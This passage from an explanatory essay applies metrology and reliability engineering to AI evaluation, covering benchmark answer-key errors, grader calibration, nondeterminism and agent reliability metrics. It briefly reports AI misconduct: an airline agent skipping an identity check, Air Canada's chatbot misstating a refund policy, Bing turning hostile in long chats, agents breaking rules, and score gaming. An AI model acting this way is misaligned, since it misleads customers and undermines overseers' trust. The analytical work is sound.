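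Calling this a laboratory effect applies the standard loosely, because ISO defines reproducibility for laboratories that use the same method. In the second part of the series, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), each laboratory makes several independent measurements of the same sample. ISO intends this design for standardized procedures that several laboratories already use regularly. Evaluator D, who supplied a calculator, has arguably measured a different system. The 3.6 points therefore combine real differences between systems with mistakes, such as C's grading program.

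Evaluators would get more from the standard if they agreed on a protocol first. Any remaining differences would then come from what the protocol did not specify. Unlike chemists, evaluators can copy a test program exactly, so the laboratory effect might almost disappear. But they would also copy the program's faults. If all five used C's grading program, their scores might agree closely and still be several points too low. ISO calls this shared error the bias of the measurement method, and comparing evaluators with one another cannot reveal it.

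With only one run per evaluator, nobody can separate the laboratory effect from random error. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 with search and 26 without. This doesn't establish that web search makes GLM worse at physics, because much of the gap came from a set of linked problems, where an early sign error spread to later ones. ISO's definitions require independent results, and answers that share one mistake aren't independent. Chandra and colleagues say the changes between the two conditions are well within the statistical uncertainty of a single run.

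### Why the same model gives different answers

The most obvious cause is sampling, where the system draws tokens at random. But answers often still vary at a temperature of zero, where the system always picks the highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time.

Answers vary partly because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of the steps can change a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 leaves 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions for each token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model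 picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same numbers each time. This showed that the order changes between two identical prompts mainly for a reason other than the common explanation, which was that a GPU works on many calculations at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order.

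The main cause is that servers process prompts from many users together in a batch, and they split up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. When the service is busy, the employee's question may be processed in a larger batch than it was an hour earlier. This can change the wording of the answer, although no other customer's text leaks into it.

In September 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

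The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the additions follow the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. The experiment measured how repeatable the text was, and a grader's verdicts on the same answers might be much more repeatable. An evaluator has to decide whether the result is the exact words or the verdict on them before measuring how much it varies.

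Conventional software had this problem first. When several processors add to one running total, the order of addition depends on which finishes first, so a floating-point total can differ slightly between runs. Programmers usually handle this by letting a test pass if the number is close enough, and a payroll program can avoid the problem by counting whole cents. But such a tolerance only works for numbers, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a text answer, as in "tax is due" and "no tax is due."

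### What a fixed seed shows

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. If the evaluator fixes the seed and the server always adds numbers in the same order, the model repeats its answer exactly at any temperature. This is useful for tracing a bug or checking whether a code change affected the answer.

Testing a model with a fixed random seed reveals little about its typical behaviour. Suppose an employer's tax-advice model warns employees about Portuguese tax in 70% of runs. With a fixed seed, an evaluator who repeats the question will see the warning every time or not at all. The result is perfectly repeatable either way, but the employer doesn't learn that three employees in ten will get no warning. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar drawback. If "yes" has a probability of 51% and "no" 49% at the normal setting, the test always returns "yes", while nearly half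 the customers who use the normal setting are told "no".

ISO defines precision as agreement between independent results, so a hundred runs with one seed don't demonstrate precision, because they are copies of a single result. An evaluator could instead choose 20 seeds in advance, run every question once with each, and publish the list. Other people could then repeat the same 20 runs exactly, and the differences among the runs would show how much the answers vary.

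A score can also be stable even when individual answers vary. Suppose the model always answers 520 of the 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 80 of them correctly, and gets the other 400 right half the time. Its average score is 72%. If the outcomes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation from run to run is 1 point, as in the example with five evaluators. Yet any two runs would differ on whether the model answered correctly for about 200 questions. The evaluator would report good repeatability, even though an employee who asked one of the 400 questions would have only a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

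Ansari and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. After corrections to the benchmark, the model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly on an average attempt and 91.4% correctly at least once in four attempts, so its success on some questions varied between attempts. Consistency metrics, which belong under reliability, count these questions separately.

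### Where does the true value come from?

Nobody can look up a true value directly, so ISO substitutes an accepted reference value. This value may come from scientific theory, from experimental work by a national or international organization, or from a consensus based on collaborative experiments. If none of these is available, ISO allows the average of a specified population of measurements.

Arithmetic questions have a reference value from theory. Many other benchmark answers come from the person who wrote the question, perhaps with a reviewer's approval, an origin that doesn't fit any of ISO's options very well. Such ground truth may be wrong, as the note in TS 42119-2 allows.

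This risk turned out to be large on physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The physicists traced 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model itself.

The cleanest comparison comes from CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. The reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and did not change the grading method. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the reviewers had cut that set from 202 questions to 116, so the two scores are less comparable.

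Some of the faulty questions had no single true value. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, and their answers differ by a factor of four. An expert had to specify the convention before the question had a single answer.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve, so a key that was good enough for an older model can become a major source of error for its successor. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and marks every correct answer to those questions as wrong. If a model really answers 70% of all questions correctly, the key causes about 4% of its apparent failures. If a model really answers 98% correctly, the key causes about half.

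Calibration normally relies on a reference that is more accurate than the instrument, but when Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, the model was more accurate than some of the reference solutions. They initially thought Astra had failed several problems in addition to the one it actually missed. When they checked with the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct.

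This method misses mistakes that the model shares with the answer key, because people check the key only when the two disagree. The review by Ansari and colleagues has the same limitation on four of its six benchmarks, where the physicists examined only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. To estimate how many errors remain, experts would also have to rework a random sample of the questions that the model apparently got right.

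### Right and wrong are not quantities

ISO 5725 covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A benchmark score roughly qualifies, because ISO accepts a value calculated from a set of observations, but the verdict on one answer does not. ISO/IEC's committee for AI has a looser idea of measurement. Its vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines performance as a "measurable result" and notes that performance can relate to qualitative findings.

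Metrology's two general guides, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), deal mainly with quantities. A typical result is a length of 50.00 ± 0.02 mm, an example from *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026). A ± range like this has no meaning for a verdict such as "right".

The VIM's term for unordered categories is nominal properties. According to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025), the VIM has no definition of uncertainty for them, and the GUM has no method for evaluating it. The difficulty is that an average and a standard deviation require distances between values, and there is no distance between two blood groups. Points on a grading rubric have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may be a much bigger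 improvement than the step from 3 to 4.

Evaluators get around this by scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is then the share of correct answers, which is a meaningful quantity. But for a single question, trueness and precision are no longer separate. The scores average 1 only if every answer is right, because no score can be higher than 1, whereas a scale's readings of a 100-gram weight can scatter above and below 100 grams and still average 100.

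If a scale is unbiased, the average of many scattered weighings approaches the true weight. The equivalent for a model's answers is a majority vote, which helps only when the model is usually right. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among three independent runs has a 78% chance of being correct if each run has a 70% chance, but only a 35% chance if each run has a 40% chance.

Bilson and colleagues propose reporting a probability for each category instead of an interval. For the question about Portugal, these might be 70% for answers that say Portugal may tax the income, 20% for answers that say it may not, and 10% for answers that don't mention it. Their framework is for models that choose from a fixed list, such as types of land cover in satellite images. With free text, someone has to sort the answers into categories before anyone can estimate the probabilities.

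The GUM series does cover one kind of pass-or-fail judgment, conformity assessment, in which an inspector compares a measured quantity, such as the concentration of mercury in industrial water, with a permitted limit. Because the measurement is uncertain, the verdict comes with a probability that the water conforms.

An employer that requires a score of at least 70% can do the same. Suppose a single run by one evaluator gives 74%. With a reproducibility of 3.6 points and roughly normal errors, the probability that the general mean is above 70% is about 86%. If the employer used only the repeatability of 1.0 point, a pass would look almost certain.

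### Calibrating a model grader

A grader is also a measuring instrument and adds its own errors to the score. Chandra and colleagues decided against using a language model as a grader for this reason. Where a problem called for a formula, they supplied values for the variables so that a program could compare numbers. Two of their questions still didn't specify a convention, so they had to accept more than one answer. Evaluators can't as easily turn advice about foreign income into a number.

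A fixed rule can also be a worse grader than a model. PHYBench, a physics benchmark with rule-based grading, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because its answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of 56 apparent errors on PHYBench to the grader, and 48 of 74 on another benchmark with rule-based grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where a language model compares the answers, they attributed only 4 of 98 to the grader. These figures count correct answers that a grader rejected and leave out wrong answers that it accepted.

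Repeated grading reduces random error but not systematic error, which affects every repeat in a similar way. Piano explains that metrologists find systematic error by calibrating the instrument against a reference standard. For a model grader, the reference would be a set of answers that experts had graded without seeing the model's grades. The set should include correct answers in unusual forms and wrong answers that sound convincing.

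From this set, the evaluator can estimate how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the rates are 95% and 10%, then:

accepted share = 0.95 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share)

A model that is right 50% of the time scores 52.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The grader overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 34. ISO warns that a method's bias can vary with the level of what is being measured, and here even the direction of the bias changes. The evaluator can recover the true share of correct answers by subtracting 0.10 from the accepted share and dividing the result by 0.85.

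The correction depends on how accurately the two rates are estimated. If the experts supplied 100 right answers and the grader accepted 95, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 89% to 98%, and this uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. The grader may also give different verdicts on the same answer, so the evaluator should run it several times on some answers to avoid attributing the grader's inconsistency to the model under test.

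The rates apply only to the grader version, instructions and kind of answer used in the calibration. A grader that does well on physics may accept confident but wrong answers about tax. An evaluator who changes the version, the instructions or the kind of answer has to calibrate again, much as a laboratory recalibrates an instrument that has drifted.

Calibration is hardest where experts disagree. If two tax accountants give the same grade to 90 of 100 answers about working abroad, the other 10 have no reference grade until someone chooses one. The accountants could ask a third colleague and take the majority grade, but a grader that matched their grades perfectly would also repeat the majority's mistakes.

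## Can reliability be shown by counting failures?

An accuracy score describes how well a model did on average, whereas reliability in the IEC's sense is about going without failure. Dependability engineers traditionally estimate reliability by running an item and dividing the number of failures by the hours it ran. To do the same for a language model, an evaluator first has to decide what performance to require, what counts as a failure, how to measure the interval and which conditions apply.

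### Filling in the definition

The required performance is easy to state for the payslip adviser but not for a general-purpose model. Such a model answers millions of varied requests, and the only requirements that apply to nearly all of them are prohibitions, such as those against inventing a law or revealing another customer's data. An evaluator can count violations, but a model that commits none could still give poor advice.

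A model's failures are harder to recognise than a pump's, especially when the model acts as an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome will count this as a success. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want evaluators to look at the process too. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects that it can't support an answer and passes the question to a person. Two evaluators can therefore get different failure counts from the same log.

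Some failures also stay hidden for a long time. In a case that Rabanser and colleagues recount, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that the airline's bereavement policy allowed a partial refund of a full fare even after the trip. The airline later refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot's error would not have appeared in a log that recorded only completed conversations.

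Like other software, a model doesn't wear out, so the natural unit for the interval is the request. If a model fails on each request independently with probability p, its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At one failure per 1,000 requests, an employee who asks 20 questions a year has a 98% chance of a year without a failure. A company whose staff ask the same model 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and a provider that answers 10 million requests a day should expect 10,000 daily failures.

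Time also matters in long sessions, where errors can build on one another. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented facts and became hostile in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. Rabanser and colleagues interpret the limit as an implicit admission that the system became less reliable as conversations went on.

Whatever unit is used, someone has to record it. Pan and colleagues note that people rarely do, so public reports of AI incidents give a count of failures but no rate. A hundred complaints could come from a thousand requests or from a billion.

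### Sampling from an operational profile

Software reliability engineers specify the "given conditions" with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a program will receive and how often each will occur. Testers draw inputs at random according to the profile, run the program on them and count the failures. If the profile is right, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use.

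Suppose two employers use the same tax adviser but have different staff:

| Subject of the question | Adviser's failure rate | Share of questions, employer A | Share of questions, employer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Bonuses | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| Work abroad | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.2%** | **7.2%** |

The same adviser fails about six times as often at employer B.

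An employer can build such a profile from a few months of logged questions. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents have no fixed distribution of demands, because they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. This objection is strong before release. After release, the provider can sample from logs of real requests, and it has far more of these than any payroll developer ever had. But the mix of requests keeps changing as customers find new uses, and it describes the average customer, who may resemble neither employer A nor employer B.

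### The rule of three

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

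p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n runs produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. If the real rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A bound of 10^-5, or one failure in 100,000, requires about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same bound requires about 470,000 runs in total.

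The bound applies to the mix of questions in the test. A sample of 1,000 questions for employer A would include only about 50 on work abroad. If the adviser got all 50 right, its failure rate on that subject could still be 6%.

Repeating questions doesn't help as much as asking new ones. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs by asking 50 questions 20 times each. If the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given question, those runs contain only 50 independent results, and the bound is again 6%.

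A computer can produce 300,000 answers quickly, but judging them at one minute each would take a person about two and a half working years. If a model grades them instead and wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, an expert would have about 300 false alarms to check, which is manageable. Failures that the grader accepts are a more serious problem because nobody looks at them. If the grader misses half of all failures, a test that finds no failures in n answers bounds the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n.

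### Targets that testing cannot reach

The reliability a system needs depends on the consequences of failure. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means a probability of dangerous failure between 10^-2 and 10^-1 per demand. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means a probability between 10^-5 and 10^-4. (Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as less than 10^-5, which is the strict end of this range.) Aviation has a much stricter target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

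By the rule of three, 30 demands without a failure support an upper bound of 10^-1 on the probability of failure per demand, and 30,000 support a bound of 10^-4. Showing that a system meets the aviation target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the standard workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system combines the outputs by voting. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours, independently of one another, all three would very rarely fail together. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli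 argued that this would take as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had already given reason to doubt independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating the chance that a system that has not yet failed will keep working. If an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of a further x hours without one is t/(t + x). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing a 10-hour flight without a failure is 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance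 of a billion is about one in a million. To be confident of a billion hours, the observer must either watch for much longer or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons, including good engineering practice and the structure of the system, and found that even a combination of them fell well short of justifying that confidence.

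Aviation regulators accept this limit and do not ask manufacturers to measure a failure rate of 10^-9 for software. Instead, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous development and checking when a failure could have worse consequences. Developers of language models can't easily copy this approach, because it depends on tracing code back to written requirements.

These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. Many uses of language models don't need rates that low, and counting failures is still useful for them. If an employer could tolerate one wrong payslip answer in 1,000, about 3,000 runs without an error on a representative sample would be good evidence that a model meets that standard, just as they would be for a payroll program.

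### Attackers, shared failures and updates

Testers who use an operational profile assume that difficult inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for them. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible, and at that rate someone who can try 1,000 times has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. The attacker can also build on what worked in earlier attempts and publish the successful prompt. A failure that occurred once in a million ordinary requests may then occur whenever someone pastes that prompt. Computer security has always had this problem, but users can attack language models in plain English.

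Language models also make it harder to gain reliability from duplication. If three pumps each fail independently 1% of the time, all three fail at once in one case in a million. But Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents using the same model tended strongly to fail together, which rules out simply multiplying their failure rates. A new mistake in a popular model also reaches all its customers on the same day, whereas a broken pump doesn't stop the pumps in other factories.

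Updates limit how much evidence an evaluator can accumulate. According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. If a provider replaced its model every month, an evaluator maintaining a bound of 10^-5 would need 300,000 new failure-free runs each time. The evaluator could carry over earlier results by assuming that the update introduced no new failures, but that is what the test was supposed to establish. Ordinary software has the same problem after a patch, but its engineers can see which lines of code changed and use reliability growth models to estimate whether failures become rarer with successive repairs.

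### Twelve measures of how agents behave

Benchmark evaluations measure almost nothing but accuracy, as Princeton University told NIST. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton want evaluators to report reliability as well, but they do not try to estimate the probability of operation without failure, which is the classical definition of reliability. They say that this definition does not transfer directly to agents because failure, the operational profile and the operating conditions are all poorly defined. They offer a "working operationalization", a set of things evaluators can measure now while researchers develop the formal definitions. They point out that software reliability engineers also counted defects before they had mature models.

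They chose four dimensions to measure by looking for concerns that recur in safety-critical industries. Flight software has to behave deterministically, which suggested consistency. Manufacturers of cars and aircraft test how equipment copes with failed sensors and extreme temperatures, which suggested robustness. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate their probabilities, which suggested predictability. In industrial process control, the SILs tie the permitted failure rate to the consequences of failure, which suggested safety.

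Rabanser and colleagues divide these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges in the table come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's results on two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What the evaluator compares | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure when the agent repeats a task | 0.55–0.87 |
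| Consistency | Trajectory, distribution | How often each type of action occurs in different runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Trajectory, sequence | The order of the actions in different runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in different runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with failing tools, as a share of normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same, with changed data formats and parameter names | 0.82–1.00 |
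| Robustness | Prompt | The same, with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence and its success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Its confidence when it succeeds and when it fails | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence and the result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
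| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the evaluator rewords the instructions, its prompt robustness is 0.9. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, so an agent that reports 90% confidence and then fails loses 0.81 on that task. A discrimination of 0.5 means the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures no better than chance.

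Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness, using only the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent mean. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity.

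### Two agents with the same accuracy

To calculate outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times, finds the share p of its runs that succeed, and averages (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 70% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task. Its consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)^2 = 0.16, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a given task is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

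A preprint of the study used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of 0 to every task that was not perfectly consistent. Four readers pointed out the error. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the preprint, *New Paper*, had reported outcome consistency from 30% to 75%. The corrected range is 55% to 87%.

Even the corrected formula overestimates consistency when there are few runs. Five runs can easily all agree by chance, and the 70% agent, whose true consistency is 0.16, would score about 0.33 on average. Princeton University defends the choice, arguing that the metric should describe the observed runs, but an employer cares about future runs. Removing the bias would lower the reported range to roughly 0.44 to 0.84.

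### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used the airline tasks, in which simulated customers want to change bookings or get refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26.

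Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero where the provider allowed it, which reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

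The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, lists two agents with a reliability of 0.82, although one answers 25.7% of the questions correctly and the other 76.2%. The least accurate agent on that page, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency because it fails so regularly.

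Agents repeated their choice of actions more consistently than the order of those actions. They also became better at estimating their average success rate, but not always at recognising which tasks they had failed. The most accurate agent overall has a discrimination of only 0.54, so its confidence ratings would be almost no help in choosing which answers to send to a person for review.

Robustness to tool failures was nearly perfect, but the test was mild. The test software made 20% of calls fail, then retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published pseudocode, the agent would see a failure in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions caused larger losses for many agents.

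Results also differed by benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to *Agent*, Princeton University's page on the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on the airline tasks because they allow fewer actions.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81 for that model, and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* reports 79.5% and 0.89 for its successor. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 8. The gap is much smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score, because accuracy errors fell by almost half and unreliability by about 40%. The evidence for a lag is stronger for outcome consistency alone, which rose only from 0.80 to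 0.83.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms. They calculate that a straight-line projection would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Is consistency always desirable?

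Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless. They let evaluators leave out any metric that conflicts with a product's purpose, and they accept that an agent with several ways to solve a task may cope better with obstacles.

Consistency can be undesirable even when a task has one right answer. Of the two agents with 70% accuracy, the inconsistent one solves 99.8% of tasks at least once in five attempts, while the consistent one solves 70% however many attempts it makes. If a program can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, the user can keep the attempt that worked.

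Rabanser and colleagues prefer the consistent agent because its developer can investigate the 30 tasks it fails and keep it away from similar ones. This works if someone can identify those tasks in advance. An employer may not notice for years that its adviser always gives the same wrong answer about Portugal, whereas two employees who received different answers might compare them. An airline still has good reason to want consistency, since approving one customer's refund and denying another's in identical circumstances could expose it to legal claims.

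### Weights and the separation from capability

The equal weights have no special justification, and Rabanser and colleagues describe their choice of metrics and aggregation as subjective. They chose the metrics before the experiments, which at least prevented them from picking ones that favoured their conclusion. The average can hide large differences between an agent's scores. For example, the agent ranked seventh overall has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, offset by the highest robustness, 0.99. An employer should probably look at the separate scores, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

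They also describe the four dimensions as independent of capability, which is only partly true. At an average accuracy of a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)^2, its value when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. It is also 0.64 at 10%, so a very weak agent gets a high score for failing consistently. The metric still adds information at present, since the most accurate agent, at 80%, has a minimum of 0.36 and scored 0.85. But the range of possible scores will shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

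The Brier score depends on accuracy too. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. This score makes up a third of the agent's reliability score, and it rises even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Weak agents can also score misleadingly high on robustness. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, that model solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but has a robustness of 0.98, perhaps because the few tasks it could solve were easy enough that it could still solve them when they were reworded.

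Rabanser and colleagues concede several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and used a language model to judge safety. They ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. They did not test the agents against deliberate attacks. They also warn that developers could optimize the scores without fixing the underlying problems, and that a consistent, well-calibrated agent can still pursue the wrong goals.

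Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable by definition, but they consider current agents too far from perfect accuracy for this to matter. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think reliability would remain a separate concern until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. Supporting a claim of such accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if none had a serious violation and the runs were independent, the rule of three would still allow a violation rate of up to 2.3%.

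## Which questions does a benchmark score speak for?

The rule of three, like any confidence interval, covers only the mix of questions from which the tester sampled. A factory inspector knows exactly what population a sample came from. Suppose an inspector draws 200 bolts at random from a lot of 5,000 and finds 10 defective. The estimated defect rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The lot is the population, so the estimate doesn't cover next week's lot or another factory's bolts.

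Evaluators usually calculate a benchmark score's margin of error with the same arithmetic, but they have no lot from which the questions were drawn. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) instead treats the questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. This assumption lets an evaluator draw conclusions about a skill instead of a particular list of questions.

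### How questions get into a benchmark

Few benchmarks use random sampling. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used any and 7.0% used it alone. Researchers more often picked items strategically from a defined range of tasks (55.2%) or filtered a larger collection by set rules (46.2%), and 43.3% of the benchmarks included questions written by hand.

Many benchmarks are also deliberately hard. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with internet access. At best, it represents the other questions that the same writers would have produced and that would have passed the same filter. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the questions it represents also depend on which models it used as a filter. Such filters are sensible for ranking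 strong models, because easy questions don't separate them, but they make the score a poor guide to how often a model correctly answers what people normally ask.

A larger sample doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose 20% of a tax adviser's 10,000 logged answers are wrong, and complaints make wrong answers twice as likely to end up in the test set. About a third of the test answers will then be wrong, whether the set has 100 answers or 1,000. The larger set will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates this kind of bias by selecting answers that users had rejected about twice as often as other answers. It recommends probability sampling, in which every task has a known chance of selection. This is easier for evaluators than for pollsters, who have to deal with people not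 responding.

Some uses of language models do have a real population. A researcher reviewing the medical literature may have 8,000 abstracts to sort into relevant and irrelevant. If people label a random 400, an interval for the model's rate of agreement with them also applies to the other 7,600. If people label all 8,000, there is no sampling error, as *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) points out, and anyone who still reports an interval has to say which population it refers to.

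### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators tend to report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

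The same score estimates both, but with different margins. Let p(i) be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Two averages over the questions matter:

- W, the variance within questions, is the average of p(i) × (1 − p(i)). It is zero if the model always gives the same verdict on the same question.
- B, the variance between questions, is the variance of the p(i) themselves. It is zero if all questions are equally hard for the model.

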